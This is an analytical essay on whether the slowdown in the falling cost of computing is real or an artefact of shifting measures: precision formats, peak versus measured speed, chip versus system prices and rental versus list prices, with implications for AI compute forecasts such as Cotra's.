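# Has the fall in the cost of computing slowed, or does it only look that way? How to tell a real slowdown from a measurement artefact

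## The apparent slowdown and the explanations offered for it

The price-performance of computing is how much computing performance a given sum of money buys. Over the 25 years to about 2015, it grew by a factor of ten roughly every four years. This growth was so regular that forecasters call it a "price-performance Moore's law", after Gordon Moore's observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at a steady interval. From the 2010s onward, people who looked up the prices and speeds of recent chips found much smaller gains. The difference may reflect a real change in what a dollar buys, a change in the records, or both, since the earlier and later figures describe different kinds of machine, measured on different tests, at prices from different sources.

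### What the figures measure

Most of the recent series count floating-point operations, which are additions and multiplications on numbers with a fractional part. A chip's speed in FLOP/s is the number of these it performs each second. Dividing that speed by the chip's price gives FLOP/s per dollar. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) uses this unit to track GPUs, with all prices in 2024 dollars. A GPU is a processor built for many parallel calculations, at first for graphics and now mainly for AI. A CPU is the main, general-purpose processor in an ordinary computer.

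Forecasters often drop the "per second" and write FLOP per dollar, meaning the total number of operations a dollar buys over the time the buyer has the machine. A chip that offers 10 billion FLOP/s per dollar and runs for three years, about 95 million seconds, delivers roughly 10^18 operations per dollar. Older series tend to use MIPS, millions of instructions per second, where an instruction is any elementary step of a program, not necessarily arithmetic.

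Two further choices can greatly change the figure for the same chip. One is precision, the number of bits the chip uses to store each number. FP32, the 32-bit format, holds about seven significant digits. Formats with fewer bits are less exact but faster. Lenovo Press lists the speed of Nvidia's B200, a recent AI chip, as 37 trillion FLOP/s at FP64, 75 trillion at FP32, 2,250 trillion at FP16, 4,500 trillion at FP8 and 9,000 trillion at FP4. At the same price, the chip's price-performance is therefore 120 times higher at FP4 than at FP32. The largest jump, thirtyfold from FP32 to FP16, comes more from separate circuits for multiplying matrices than from the shorter numbers. An analyst who used FP32 figures for old chips and FP16 figures for new ones would count that thirtyfold difference as progress, whatever had happened to prices.

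The other choice is between peak and measured performance. Peak performance, calculated from the chip's specification, is the most operations the chip could do if every arithmetic unit were busy in every clock cycle. Measured performance is what the chip achieves on some task, often a benchmark (a standard test). It is nearly always lower, because arithmetic units sit idle while data is fetched. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, lists software support, the type of workload, memory bandwidth and the links between chips among the reasons the two differ.

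### The 2017 investigation

In November 2017 the research group AI Impacts tried to check whether the long-run trend was still on course. Its *2017 trend in the cost of computing* (2017) is still a useful place to start, partly because it is so open about how poor the data were. The researchers wanted consistent figures for the speed, launch price and release date of many machines, but had trouble finding them. Some sources gave a number of FLOPS without explanation. Twice, what was supposedly the same benchmark gave substantially different results at different dates, apparently because somebody had updated it. For many machines, the researchers could not find a launch price.

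They narrowed the search to GPUs, by then the cheapest source of computing. Cloud computing had cost about a hundred times as much in 2015, and its price had only roughly halved since. Two data sets seemed good enough to use.

The first came from Wikipedia's lists of Nvidia and AMD graphics processors and of Xeon Phi processors, with some dates and prices from elsewhere. The researchers compared each chip's peak FP32 performance with what they took to be the maker's recommended price at launch, and left out chips with no listed price. The plotted points suggested that performance per dollar rose somewhere between about threefold in eight years and tenfold in ten, which gave the headline figure of a tenfold gain every 10 to 16 years.

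The same lists included FP64 speeds, for which the trend looked far worse, with no progress in five years and then some decline. The researchers disregarded this trend. Many of the chips ran FP64 up to 32 times slower than FP32 or did not offer it, most likely because designers were giving up FP64 speed, which few of their customers needed, to get more FP32 speed. That seems a sensible reading, and it means that the choice of precision alone decided whether these chips appeared to be getting better or worse value.

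The second data set used measured performance. PassMark, a company that publishes benchmark results for personal computers, keeps a web page of the GPUs that score highest per dollar, and AI Impacts collected old copies of it from the Internet Archive. Prices were those on the day of each copy, so a chip from 2010 could appear in 2013 at a discount. The highest scores were erratic because a cheap chip would appear in one copy and vanish from the next, a pattern that real progress in hardware would not produce. AI Impacts therefore tracked the 95th percentile of the top 50. That percentile fitted an exponential curve well, with a doubling time of 3.7 years, or a tenfold gain in about 12 years.

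The agreement between the two results is some evidence for both, because the data sets do not share their most obvious weaknesses. One uses specifications and launch prices, and the other uses the PassMark benchmark and current prices, so an error in launch prices, for example, would not affect the PassMark figure.

AI Impacts then compared these rates with two baselines. Price-performance had grown tenfold about every four years over the previous 25 years, and about every eight years over the previous 75. Both baselines come from other researchers' older series, which AI Impacts had reviewed in *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015). The eight-year figure is for FLOPS; the figure for MIPS over the same span is about five years. The size of the slowdown depends heavily on the baseline. A tenfold gain was taking 2.5 to 4 times as long as it had under the 25-year trend, but 1.25 to 2 times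 as long as under the 75-year trend. Imperfect data could account for a slowdown at the low end of the second range.

The researchers saw no slowing within the two sets of GPU records between 2011 and 2017, and progress was about as slow at the start of the period as at the end. The slowdown appears when one compares the slope of these records with one that other people fitted to other machines, mostly in earlier years. AI Impacts granted that the difference in measures "might explain a difference in rates of progress."

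The group warned that its own method could bias its results. When a calculation gave a result its researchers could not believe, they looked for the mistake. People who work this way stop looking once the answer seems reasonable, so any remaining errors are likely to be "biased toward giving results that we find believable." The researchers knew of no good remedy.

### Converting between rates, and what hangs on them

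Writers describe the same growth in price-performance by the time it takes to grow tenfold, the time it takes to double, or the yearly percentage increase, and the three are easy to confuse. If price-performance grows tenfold in T years, it doubles in 0.301 × T years and grows by 1/T orders of magnitude a year, or 100 × (10^(1/T) − 1) percent.

| Tenfold time | Doubling time | Growth a year | Orders of magnitude a year | Time to a thousandfold gain | Where the rate appears in AI Impacts' work |
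|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 1.2 years | 78% | 0.25 | 12 years | 25-year baseline |
| 8 years | 2.4 years | 33% | 0.125 | 24 years | 75-year baseline |
| 10 years | 3.0 years | 26% | 0.10 | 30 years | GPU peak FP32, fast end |
| 12 years | 3.6 years | 21% | 0.083 | 36 years | PassMark, rounded |
| 16 years | 4.8 years | 15% | 0.063 | 48 years | GPU peak FP32, slow end |

A project that needs a thousand times more computing than its budget now allows would become affordable in 12 years at the old rate and 36 years at the PassMark rate.

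AI forecasts have relied on this kind of calculation. The best-known example is a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra of the funder Open Philanthropy, which estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI system able to transform the economy, and when somebody would be able to afford it. To estimate the date, Cotra assumed that the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years for about 50 years. That is a tenfold gain every 8.3 years, close to the 75-year baseline.

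Cotra knew that recent progress had been slower, and *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines*, a critique of her forecast, reproduces her reasoning. Price-performance had doubled only every three to four years between about 2008 and 2018, which she thought probably reflected diminishing returns in chip manufacturing. But the faster trend had lasted much longer and survived several changes of technology, and a technical adviser had told her that Nvidia's newest chip was a large step up from its predecessor. She chose a rate in between. Her critic found both reasons for expecting faster progress weak, expected the cost of computing to halve every three to four years or more slowly, and thought there was about an 80% chance that her hardware milestones were too optimistic. A reader then asked whether both of them were considering the right quantity, since specialised chips and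 lower precision might be making computation for AI cheaper much faster than computation in general.

A 2022 forecasting tournament put related questions to superforecasters, people with unusually good records at prediction. Hadshar (2023), in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, entered their answers into Cotra's model. The superforecasters' answers implied that hardware prices would halve every 4.1 years, a gain of about 70 times over 25 years, compared with about a thousand times at Cotra's rate. Using their figures for hardware prices, spending and software efficiency moved the model's median date from 2050 to about 2090. Growth in spending contributed most to this shift, and the halving time of hardware prices was the other main cause.

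That disagreement arose partly because Cotra counted savings specific to machine learning, such as further cuts in precision, while the tournament had asked for the retail price of ordinary FLOPS. Outdated data also contributed. One team reported that five of its eight forecasters had used faulty figures. Many had relied only on an outdated Wikipedia article, so most of the team predicted future prices higher than those already available.

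According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Cotra's forecast was close on FLOP per dollar but badly wrong about how fast algorithms would improve, so a date in the 2050s no longer seems plausible. Her hardware assumption looks a little cautious beside the 49% a year that Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) gives for AI chips since 2023, though that figure uses yet another measure of performance.

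### The explanations on offer

Katja Grace (2017), in *Price performance Moore's Law seems slow*, a short post that accompanied the AI Impacts investigation, listed possible explanations for the odd results. She tentatively concluded that computing prices were falling more slowly than before. She thought the new measures might be producing the difference but probably were not, which is a firmer view than the investigation took.

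She also reported that recent hardware was often much cheaper than the old trend predicted, and sometimes more expensive, depending on which historical record the trend came from. This was puzzling because, if progress had slowed, recent hardware should have been more expensive than predicted. She suggested that she and her colleagues might be converting badly between metrics, that there might have been a burst of faster growth between the old records and the new that nobody had captured, or that their investigation might still contain mistakes.

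Grace offered these three explanations only for why recent prices did not match the level predicted by the old trend line. Later sections treat each as an alternative to a real slowdown, but an explanation for the difference in level may not explain why the new trend line was flatter.

Measurement errors matter more over short periods. As Grace pointed out, a trend spanning ten or fifteen orders of magnitude is still clear even if some data points are wrong by a factor of a thousand. Between 2011 and 2017, the old rate would have produced a gain of about 32 times and the PassMark rate a gain of about 3.2 times. These differ by only a factor of ten, so errors that large could hide the difference.

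### Level and slope

A little algebra separates the errors that could produce a false slowdown from those that could not. Let P(t) be true price-performance in year t, and M(t) the figure in somebody's data. Suppose several errors each multiply the true value by some factor. On a logarithmic scale, where steady growth is a straight line, the errors add:

log M(t) = log P(t) + e₁(t) + e₂(t) + …

The slope of the measured line is therefore

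measured growth = true growth + drift in e₁ + drift in e₂ + …

where the drift in an error is the amount by which it changes each year. An error that stays constant has no drift. It moves the whole line up or down and leaves the slope as it was. If every price in a data set is twice what buyers really paid, the level is wrong by a factor of two and the growth rate is right.

AI Impacts relied on this reasoning twice. It did not know how to compare PassMark scores with FLOP/s, but argued that the trend in the scores should still be informative. It also assumed that peak performance exceeds actual performance by a roughly constant factor, so a trend in one would also appear in the other.

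The second assumption can fail. In 2020 Cotra assumed that people training AI models got about a third of peak performance out of their chips. By 2022, according to Hadshar, Cotra thought the share had risen to perhaps a half. Both numbers are rough, but taken at face value they imply that the performance users obtained grew faster than peak performance by about 0.09 orders of magnitude a year, slightly more than the entire PassMark trend. If peak price-performance was growing at the PassMark rate, an analyst who looked only at peak figures for those two years would have missed half the progress or more. Gains from better use of chips cannot last, because a chip running at half its peak can at most double its performance. They probably did not cause the 2017 result either, because the PassMark data, which measure performance directly, gave about the same slope as the peak figures.

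Of the errors Grace suggests, a wrong conversion between MIPS and FLOPS doesn't change the slope if the same wrong factor applies throughout. It can change the slope when an analyst joins an old series to a new one and draws a single line through both, because the error then creates a step at the join. In a joined series of twenty years, a tenfold step raises or lowers the average rate between the first and last points by 0.05 orders of magnitude a year. Remaining errors in individual prices mostly scatter the points around the line. To turn the old rate into the new one, they would have to bias the figures in one direction, by more each year, until the 2017 figures were too low by a factor of ten relative to those for 2011.

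Unseen growth is a different kind of explanation because it requires no error in either slope. Both lines could be correct, with a jump in the years between them. Recent hardware would then be cheaper than the old trend predicted while improving more slowly, the combination that puzzled Grace in most of her comparisons. The slower rate after 2011 would be real, but a tenfold jump just before it would have offset all the progress lost to the slower rate by 2017.

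Economists have given the most thought to one further condition: an error that drifts at the same rate in both periods cannot create an apparent slowdown, because it lowers both growth rates equally. *Does the United States Have a Productivity Slowdown or a Measurement Problem?* (Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf, 2016) applies this test to output per hour in American business, which grew by about 3¼% a year from 1995 to 2004 and by over 1¾ percentage points less in the decade that followed. Many commentators suspected that official statistics were missing the gains from information technology. The three economists agreed that the statistics missed a good deal, but wrote of this bias, "The question is whether it is larger than it used to be." They argued that the statistics had missed a good deal in the 1990s as well.

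Byrne and Reinsdorf (2017) report in their summary, *Does Growing Mismeasurement Explain Disappointing Growth?*, that official figures understated the fall in computer prices by more after 2004 than before. But by then the United States made far fewer computers, so the larger error applied to a much smaller part of the economy. Better price indexes for computers and communications equipment added almost 0.3 percentage points a year to growth in the earlier period and about 0.1 in the later one, so correcting the figures made the measured slowdown slightly worse.

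## Checking that both periods use the same measure of performance

An old series and a new one can both be accurate and still give a false slowdown when an analyst sets one after the other, because they may measure performance in different ways. Suppose a machine's score on measure B is r times its score on measure A. Then, in orders of magnitude a year,

growth in B = growth in A + growth in r.

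A constant r, like any constant error, doesn't change the slope. If r rises, the same machines improve faster on B than on A. Switching from A in the old period to B in the new one will then hide part of a real slowdown, while switching from B to A may show a slowdown that never happened. Writers on computing prices have changed the unit of work, how they determine a machine's speed, the number of bits and the equipment included in the price, often several at once.

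### Instructions and floating-point operations

The fastest historical rates come from series that measure performance in MIPS (millions of instructions per second). A 2022 review by Epoch AI lists three of them, in which performance per dollar grew tenfold every 5.2 to 5.6 years. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom produced one of the three in 2008, with a tenfold time of 5.6 years, and also fitted a trend in FLOP/s (floating-point operations per second), which gave 7.7 years. Their MIPS trend equals 0.179 orders of magnitude a year and their FLOP/s trend 0.130, while the PassMark data for GPUs grew at 0.083. Starting from the FLOP/s trend therefore removes about half of the apparent fall from 0.179 to 0.083.

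The factor for converting MIPS into FLOP/s has changed enormously over time, so a fixed factor won't work. *Hardware Trends Impacting Floating-Point Computations In Scientific Applications* (Dongarra, Gunnels and colleagues, 2024) recounts that computers into the mid-1950s typically did floating-point arithmetic in software, so each operation took many machine cycles. In the 1980s, separate chips such as Intel's 8087 took over floating-point arithmetic, and in 1989 Intel built the circuits into its main processor. Recent chips do far more floating-point work per cycle. Nvidia's V100, a data-centre GPU from 2017, has 640 tensor cores, which are circuits for multiplying small matrices, and each completes 128 floating-point operations per clock cycle.

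Given this history, FLOP/s should have grown faster than MIPS, so switching from an old MIPS series to a new FLOP/s series should hide a slowdown. Sandberg and Bostrom's two trends show the opposite. They are probably based on different machines. If so, the gap between them isn't due only to the unit, and the "half" above is only a rough guide.

US export officials had a similar problem with MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second), which they used to rate computers. When they replaced it, in a rule in the Federal Register (2006), they complained that it rated cheap microprocessor systems as highly as vector machines, expensive computers that apply one instruction to a whole row of numbers.

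### Peak speed and delivered speed

Peak speed is the number of arithmetic units multiplied by the number of operations each can finish per second. Nvidia's K40, from 2013, has 15 blocks of 64 FP64 units. Each unit can finish one fused multiply-add (a × b + c in a single step) per clock cycle, which by convention counts as two operations. At 745 million cycles a second, the peak is 15 × 64 × 2 × 745 million, or 1.43 trillion FLOP/s. This calculation leaves out any time the units spend waiting for data.

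AI Impacts assumed in 2017 that peak speed exceeds actual speed by a roughly constant factor. Figures from Dongarra and colleagues suggest that this has not held since, at least for some tasks. Between the V100 of 2017 and the B200 of 2024, peak FP16 speed on tensor cores rose 18-fold, from 125 trillion to 2,250 trillion FLOP/s. Memory bandwidth, the rate at which the chip can fetch data, rose only ninefold, from 0.9 to 8 terabytes a second. A program that spends its time waiting for memory therefore gained about half of what the peak figures imply. Over seven years, that gap adds about 0.04 orders of magnitude a year to the peak trend, which is half the entire PassMark rate. Switching from older benchmark results to newer peak speeds can therefore hide a slowdown.

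Software has the opposite effect, because programmers need time to learn how to use new circuits. As late as 2020 the developer Grigory Sapunov wrote that he knew of nobody who had got near the V100's peak of 120 trillion FLOP/s on a real task. Summit and Frontier, two American supercomputers, improved their scores on a benchmark for low-precision arithmetic partly because engineers wrote better code for it. Peak figures include this sort of gain in the year the chip appears, which is too early, whereas benchmark scores rise over the years that follow.

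Measured growth in supercomputer performance also depends on the benchmark. HPL, the test behind the TOP500 ranking of supercomputers, has a machine solve a large, dense system of equations in FP64. HPCG depends much more on memory, and HPL-MxP allows lower precision. Top machines' HPL-MxP scores have generally risen faster than their HPL scores. Switching between versions of the same benchmark can also distort measured growth. AI Impacts found fivefold disparities between versions of Geekbench, a popular benchmark. In a six-year series that switched versions, a fivefold jump would change measured average growth by 0.12 orders of magnitude a year.

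### One GPU market, three growth rates

AI Impacts' *2019 recent trends in GPU price per FLOPS* (2020), by Asya Bergal, shows most clearly how numerical precision affects a trend. She used about 38,000 prices for 352 GPUs, which PassMark had gathered between 2011 and early 2020, and matched them to peak speeds from TechPowerUp, a hardware database. To exclude unusual bargains, she dropped the cheapest 5% of offers in each period of 10 or 30 days, then fitted an exponential curve to the cheapest that remained. She also looked at launch prices.

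| Type of operation | Tenfold time, launch prices | Tenfold time, prices at the time of sale | Epoch AI's restatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 12.5 years | 17 years | 14.7 years |
| FP16 | 8 years | 10 years | 10.0 years |
| FP16 with fused multiply-add | 4 years | 4.5 years | 6.1 years |

Bergal's headline figures were 17, 10 and 5 years. Those in the last column come from Epoch AI's 2022 review and differ somewhat, but in every column the slowest trend takes more than twice as long as the fastest. The FP16 data begin only in 2014 or 2015, so the rows cover slightly different years. This probably doesn't explain the gap, since the best FP32 value at launch prices had not improved since 2017.

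In the third row, Bergal used tensor speed for chips with tensor cores and ordinary FP16 speed for all others. The V100's tensor speed is four times its ordinary FP16 speed. Spread over the five years of data, a fourfold increase adds 0.12 orders of magnitude a year. That is the entire difference between a tenfold time of 10 years and one of 4.5, so the introduction of tensor cores is enough to explain the fastest of the three trends.

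Epoch AI objected that this trend is based on nine data points, because Bergal's method keeps only the chips that offer the best value at each date. Her statistical range for the version with current prices, 4 to 5.2 years, probably understates the uncertainty, because many of those prices belong to the same few chips. Epoch AI's own FP16 trend, from 91 GPUs, was not significantly different from its FP32 trend. So neither 4.5 nor 6.1 years is very reliable as an exact figure, but the fourfold step comes from the chip's specification and does not depend on a regression.

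Three people, one of them an Nvidia employee, told Bergal that circuits for different precisions compete for space on a chip. She suggested that FP16 might have improved faster because it was "catching up" as designers gave it more space. *AI and ML Accelerator Survey and Trends* (2022) describes a similar pattern among AI chips in general. Within any one number format, peak speed rose by at most 1.5 orders of magnitude in ten years, and much of the overall gain came from support for shorter formats. A series that stays in FP32, as Our World in Data's does, therefore makes recent progress look slower than it was for people training AI models. A series that switches from FP32 to FP16 partway makes progress look faster than it was.

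Comparisons that mix precisions are easy to miss. *A Survey of Numerical Methods Utilizing Mixed Precision Arithmetic* (2020) puts the V100's tensor cores at 12 times the FP16 peak of the preceding generation. But Nvidia's *Tesla V100 Data Sheet* (2018) lists 125 trillion FLOP/s for the tensor cores, and the preceding chip, the P100, reached 21.2 trillion at FP16, so the factor is about 6. The factor of 12 comes from comparing the tensor cores with the P100's FP32 speed.

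### Why FP64 went backwards

In the 2017 data, price-performance fell at FP64 while it improved at FP32. This could happen because Nvidia changed how much of each data-centre chip it gave to FP64 circuits. AnandTech's *NVIDIA Announces Tesla P100 Accelerator* lists FP64 speed as a third of FP32 speed on the K40, a thirty-second on the later M40, and half on the P100. The M40 was 1.6 times as fast as the K40 at FP32 but about a seventh as fast at FP64. This was a design choice, since Nvidia could still build fast FP64 circuits and the P100 then reached 5.3 trillion FLOP/s at FP64.

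Nvidia has recently made the same choice on a larger scale. According to Nvidia, a rack of 72 GB200 chips has a peak FP64 performance of 2,880 trillion FLOP/s, while a rack of 72 GB300s, the next model, has a peak of 100 trillion. A series based on FP64 would show this 29-fold cut as a collapse in performance per dollar.

People who need FP64 accuracy have lost less than this implies, because they can get it from low-precision circuits. In preliminary HPL results reported by Dongarra and colleagues, a B200 reached 34.5 trillion FLOP/s on its FP64 circuits and 68.4 trillion when software emulated FP64 with 8-bit integers. Nvidia also cut 8-bit integer speed about 30-fold on the GB300, so this method is much slower there. Another method solves a system of equations mostly in FP16 and then corrects the errors in FP64. On the A100, the V100's successor, it was 4.4 times as fast as doing everything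 in FP64.

### Weighting operations by their bits

One answer to the precision problem is to count bits as well as operations. US export officials did this with total processing performance (TPP), which they use to decide which chips need a licence. The definition in the Federal Register (2023) comes to

TPP = peak trillions of operations per second × bits in each number the chip multiplies.

TPP weights each operation by its number of bits, so a 4-bit operation counts as a quarter of a 16-bit one. A chip that does 300 trillion operations a second at 16 bits and one that does 600 trillion at 8 bits both have a TPP of 4,800. If a chip handles several formats, the one with the highest TPP counts. The rule excludes the higher speeds that some chips reach on sparse matrices, where they can skip the many zero entries.

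This weighting is useful mainly because it cancels gains that come only from shorter numbers. The B200's speed doubles each time the number of bits halves, from FP16 to FP8 to FP4, so its TPP is 36,000 in all three formats. Shorter numbers also take proportionally less memory and bandwidth, so the weighting roughly follows the amount of data a chip handles.

Whether a 4-bit operation does a quarter of the useful work is an empirical question. *QuEST* (2025), which presents a method for training language models at low precision, uses this formula for a model's loss, a measure of its prediction errors:

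loss = A × (N × eff(P))^(−α) + B × D^(−β) + E

Here N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model), D is the amount of training text, P is the number of bits, and A, B, E, α and β are constants fitted to results. The factor eff(P) reduces the parameter count to account for low precision. If eff(4) were 0.5, a 4-bit model would do as well as a full-precision model with half as many parameters. Since the number of training operations is roughly proportional to N × D, eff(4) is also an estimate of how much a 4-bit operation contributes relative to a full-precision one. Using TPP in effect assumes that this value is 0.25.

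In 2024 that looked about right, or even generous. *Scaling Laws for Precision* (2024) found that the best training precision was 7 to 8 bits, and that going below 4 bits would require models more than four times larger. With the *QuEST* method, the best trade-off between accuracy and model size moved to around 4 bits. A 4-bit model beats a 16-bit model that takes up the same memory only if eff(4) is more than a quarter.

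Large training runs support a higher value for 4-bit operations. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) describes a model with 12 billion parameters, trained on 10 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) in NVFP4, Nvidia's 4-bit format. Throughout training, its loss stayed close to that of a run in FP8, an 8-bit format, and its scores on most tests were comparable. The two runs did about the same number of operations, so each 4-bit operation was worth nearly as much as an 8-bit one, although TPP would count it as half.

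October 2026 comparisons with 16-bit training are less favourable to 4-bit training. In *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026), six 4-bit versions of an 8-billion-parameter model finished with losses 0.87% to 2.88% above the 16-bit version's. The best of them kept its last four blocks of layers at 16 bits. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (2026) introduces a recipe that closes only part of the gap with 16-bit training, and notes that short trials do not reliably predict which recipe will perform best in a long run.

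Even these small percentages matter, because loss falls slowly as computing grows. If, for illustration, loss falls as the 0.05 power of computing, making up a deficit of 0.87% would take about 19% more computation, and making up 2.88% would take about 76% more. On that assumption, an operation in the 4-bit runs was worth between about 0.57 and 0.84 of a 16-bit operation. The estimate is crude, partly because some of the work in such runs stays at higher precision, but it is well above a quarter.

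TPP seems to understate what an AI developer gains for the money from using shorter numbers, but also to overstate the progress in making chips. *The Deep Learning Revolution and Its Implications for Computer Architecture* (2019) gives the number of full adders, a basic arithmetic circuit, that a multiplier needs: 576 for FP32, 121 for FP16 and 64 for bfloat16, another 16-bit format. An FP16 multiplier is therefore about a fifth the size of an FP32 one, so a designer could fit nearly five in the same space. Their combined TPP would be more than twice as high with no advance in manufacturing.

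### The P100 and the GB300

Nvidia's P100 came out in 2016 and its GB300 in 2025. According to Epoch AI, the GB300 has about 200 times the P100's performance and costs about 5.5 times its launch price after adjusting for inflation, which makes the GB300's price-performance 37 times higher.

The figure of 200 is the ratio of the GB300's TPP to the P100's. Nvidia lists 18.7 trillion FLOP/s at FP16 for the version of the P100 that fits ordinary servers, so its TPP is 18.7 × 16, or 299. For the GB300, Nvidia lists 15,000 trillion FLOP/s at FP4, so its TPP is 15,000 × 4, or 60,000.

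At FP32, the P100 reaches 9.3 trillion FLOP/s. Nvidia gives 6,000 trillion for a rack of 72 GB300s, or about 83 trillion each. That is nine times the P100's performance, but dividing by the price ratio gives only a 1.6-fold improvement in price-performance. The table shows the same calculation for other measures, using Epoch AI's price ratio throughout.

| Measure | P100 | GB300 | Performance ratio | Price-performance ratio | Tenfold time |
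|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP64, trillion FLOP/s | 4.7 | 1.4 | 0.3 | 0.05 | none: it fell |
| FP32, trillion FLOP/s | 9.3 | 83 | 9 | 1.6 | 42 years |
| Memory bandwidth, terabytes a second | 0.73 | 8 | 11 | 2.0 | 30 years |
| FP16, trillion FLOP/s | 18.7 | 2,500 | 134 | 24 | 6.5 years |
| TPP | 299 | 60,000 | 200 | 37 | 5.7 years |
| Fastest format, trillion operations a second | 18.7 | 15,000 | 802 | 146 | 4.2 years |

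The gap between 1.6 and 37 comes entirely from the newer chip. The P100 has nearly the same TPP at FP32 as at FP16, because it has no tensor cores and its speed doubles when the number of bits halves. On the GB300, moving from FP32 to FP16 on the tensor cores raises TPP 15-fold. Moving to FP4 raises it by another factor of 1.5, because Nvidia gave the GB300 extra speed in that format alone.

An analyst could misread the data sheets in two ways. First, Nvidia's tensor-core speeds for the GB300 rack are for sparse matrices unless otherwise noted, and an analyst who missed this would calculate an FP16 gain of 49 instead of 24. Second, the tensor cores also support a format called TF32, which shortens FP32 numbers before multiplying them. An analyst who mistook TF32 for FP32 would calculate an FP32 gain of 24 instead of 1.6.

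For work that is mostly matrix multiplication, such as AI training, the FP16 and TPP rows are the most relevant. A program that needs ordinary FP32 arithmetic has gained very little per dollar in nine years. Work limited by memory has gained a factor of 2, or about 7 if the user can also store numbers in NVFP4 instead of FP16. (NVFP4 takes about 4.5 bits per number, because each group of 16 numbers shares an 8-bit scale factor.) The price of a given level of AI output is a different measure. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) finds that it falls five- to tenfold a year, with better algorithms contributing more than better hardware.

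### Chips and whole systems

Older series mostly price complete computers, while the GPU series price a card or a chip. The two are related by

system price-performance = chip price-performance × chips' share of the system's price,

provided that the system gets full use of its chips. If the share stays constant, the slopes agree. If buyers spend a growing part of their money on networks, cooling and other equipment, the share falls, and a chip-only series overstates progress. A GB300 rack also contains 36 CPUs and the links that join its 72 GPUs, none of which is in the chip price that Epoch AI uses.

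Switching from one basis to the other can also create a large step in the series. In 2017 the cheapest GPU cost about $0.03 per billion FLOP/s, and top supercomputers cost about $3. Only part of that hundredfold gap comes from pricing whole systems, because the machines and the tests also differ. In a twenty-year series that began with supercomputers and ended with graphics cards, the gap would add 0.1 orders of magnitude a year to the apparent fall in cost, more than the whole PassMark trend. Such a switch might also help explain why Grace often found recent hardware cheaper than the old trends predicted, even though hardware was improving more slowly.

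Most of these series also leave out electricity, but that probably makes little difference to the slope, because power draw has risen by about the same factor as price. The faster version of the P100 drew 300 watts, and the GB300 draws up to 1,400, or 4.7 times as much.

### Refitting both periods in one measure

An analyst can test the effect of a change of measure using machines that have scores on both measures. For each machine, the analyst plots the logarithm of the ratio between the two scores against the machine's release date. If the line is flat, a fixed conversion factor is enough. Otherwise, its slope is the amount to add to or subtract from one trend before comparing it with the other. The analyst then fits trends to the old and new periods using one measure, and again using the other. If a slowdown appears both times, the change of measure did not cause it.

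The specifications above are enough for a rough check of precision. On the K40, the K80 (two similar processors on one card) and the M40, FP16 ran at the same speed as FP32. On the P100 it ran twice as fast, and on the GB300 about 30 times as fast. The ratio of FP16 to FP32 speed was therefore flat before 2016, so the slow progress that AI Impacts found between 2011 and 2017 cannot have come from counting FP32 operations instead of FP16. From the P100 to the GB300, the ratio grew by 0.13 orders of magnitude a year, which is more than the entire PassMark rate. Any slowdown after 2016 that appears only in FP32 may be a result of how Nvidia chose to allocate its transistors.

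There is much less evidence on MIPS and FLOP/s, because few published trends cover the same machines in both units. The FLOP/s trend of 7.7 years is close to AI Impacts' 75-year baseline, and GPU progress had slowed by at most a factor of about two relative to that baseline. Epoch AI's larger sample of GPUs gives a rate close enough to the old one to remove most of that slowdown, so how much remains depends on which GPU records one trusts.

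## Checking the price and performance records for errors

Two trends measured in the same unit can still differ because some of the underlying figures are wrong. The slow GPU trend covers only about six years, so even an error of a factor of two matters. Prices are usually harder to establish than speeds, because a chip's specification gives its peak speed, while its price depends on who buys it, when and on what terms.

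### Kinds of price

A data set may hold any of five kinds of price, and compilers do not always say which.

| Kind of price | What it is | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Launch list price | The maker's recommended price at release | It misses later discounts and shortages |
| Shop price | What sellers ask on a given date | It mixes new chips with old stock, and nobody may be paying it |
| Transaction price | What buyers paid | Most deals are private, and large buyers get discounts |
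| Rental rate | The price of an hour's use | It includes power, buildings and the owner's profit, and varies with the length of the contract |
| Internal cost | What a firm spends on chips it designs for itself | It leaves out a chip seller's profit, and firms rarely publish it |

Let q be the recorded price divided by the price the analyst wants to track. Because price-performance has price in the denominator,

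measured growth = true growth − growth in q.

If the old figures are list prices and the new ones are discounted transaction prices, the cost of computing seems to have fallen faster than it did. Switching from list prices to shop prices during a shortage, when shops charge more than the list price, makes the fall look slower than it was.

Bergal's FP32 trends give an idea of the size of the effect. They show price performance improving tenfold every 12.5 years at launch prices and every 17 years at sale prices. The difference between these rates is 0.021 orders of magnitude a year, or a quarter of the PassMark trend.

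Shortages can cause larger errors. Between 2020 and 2022, shops and resellers often charged far more than list price for graphics cards. If shop prices were double the list price for the last two years of a six-year series, a line fitted to the shop prices would have a slope about 0.067 orders of magnitude a year lower than one fitted to the list prices. That difference is most of the PassMark rate of 0.083. The effect is smaller in a longer series. Epoch AI's GPU data run from 2006 to 2021, ending during the shortage, and Epoch AI does not specify in its write-up which kind of price they contain. If they are list prices, and buyers paid double for the last year and a half, performance per dollar at the prices buyers paid grew by about 0.111 orders of magnitude a year instead of 0.122.

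Converting a rent into a purchase price can give strange results. AI Impacts estimated that Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), chips that Google designed for machine learning, provided about 1.05 billion FLOP/s per dollar, while the best GPUs provided about 30 times as much. The TPU figure matches the speed of the TPU that Google began renting out in 2018, 180 trillion FLOP/s, divided by three years' rent at $6.50 an hour. When a reader raised the subject, AI Impacts replied that it was puzzled too, since people seemed to consider TPUs much better than the alternatives, and guessed that Google's cloud price was high compared with its internal price. A series that moved from bought GPUs to rented TPUs would show a sharp fall in price-performance, even if Google's own computing was getting cheaper.

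### H100 rents in October 2026

Measures of the rental price of the H100, a data-centre GPU that Nvidia released in 2022, differed widely in the same month. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compares an index of completed rentals, at $2.74 an hour on 16 October, with a sample of advertised rates, whose provisional median for the week of 12 to 18 October was 29% higher, at $3.53. An analyst who used the transaction index for one year and the advertised rates for the next would introduce a false price increase of 0.11 orders of magnitude, which is more than a year's progress at the PassMark rate.

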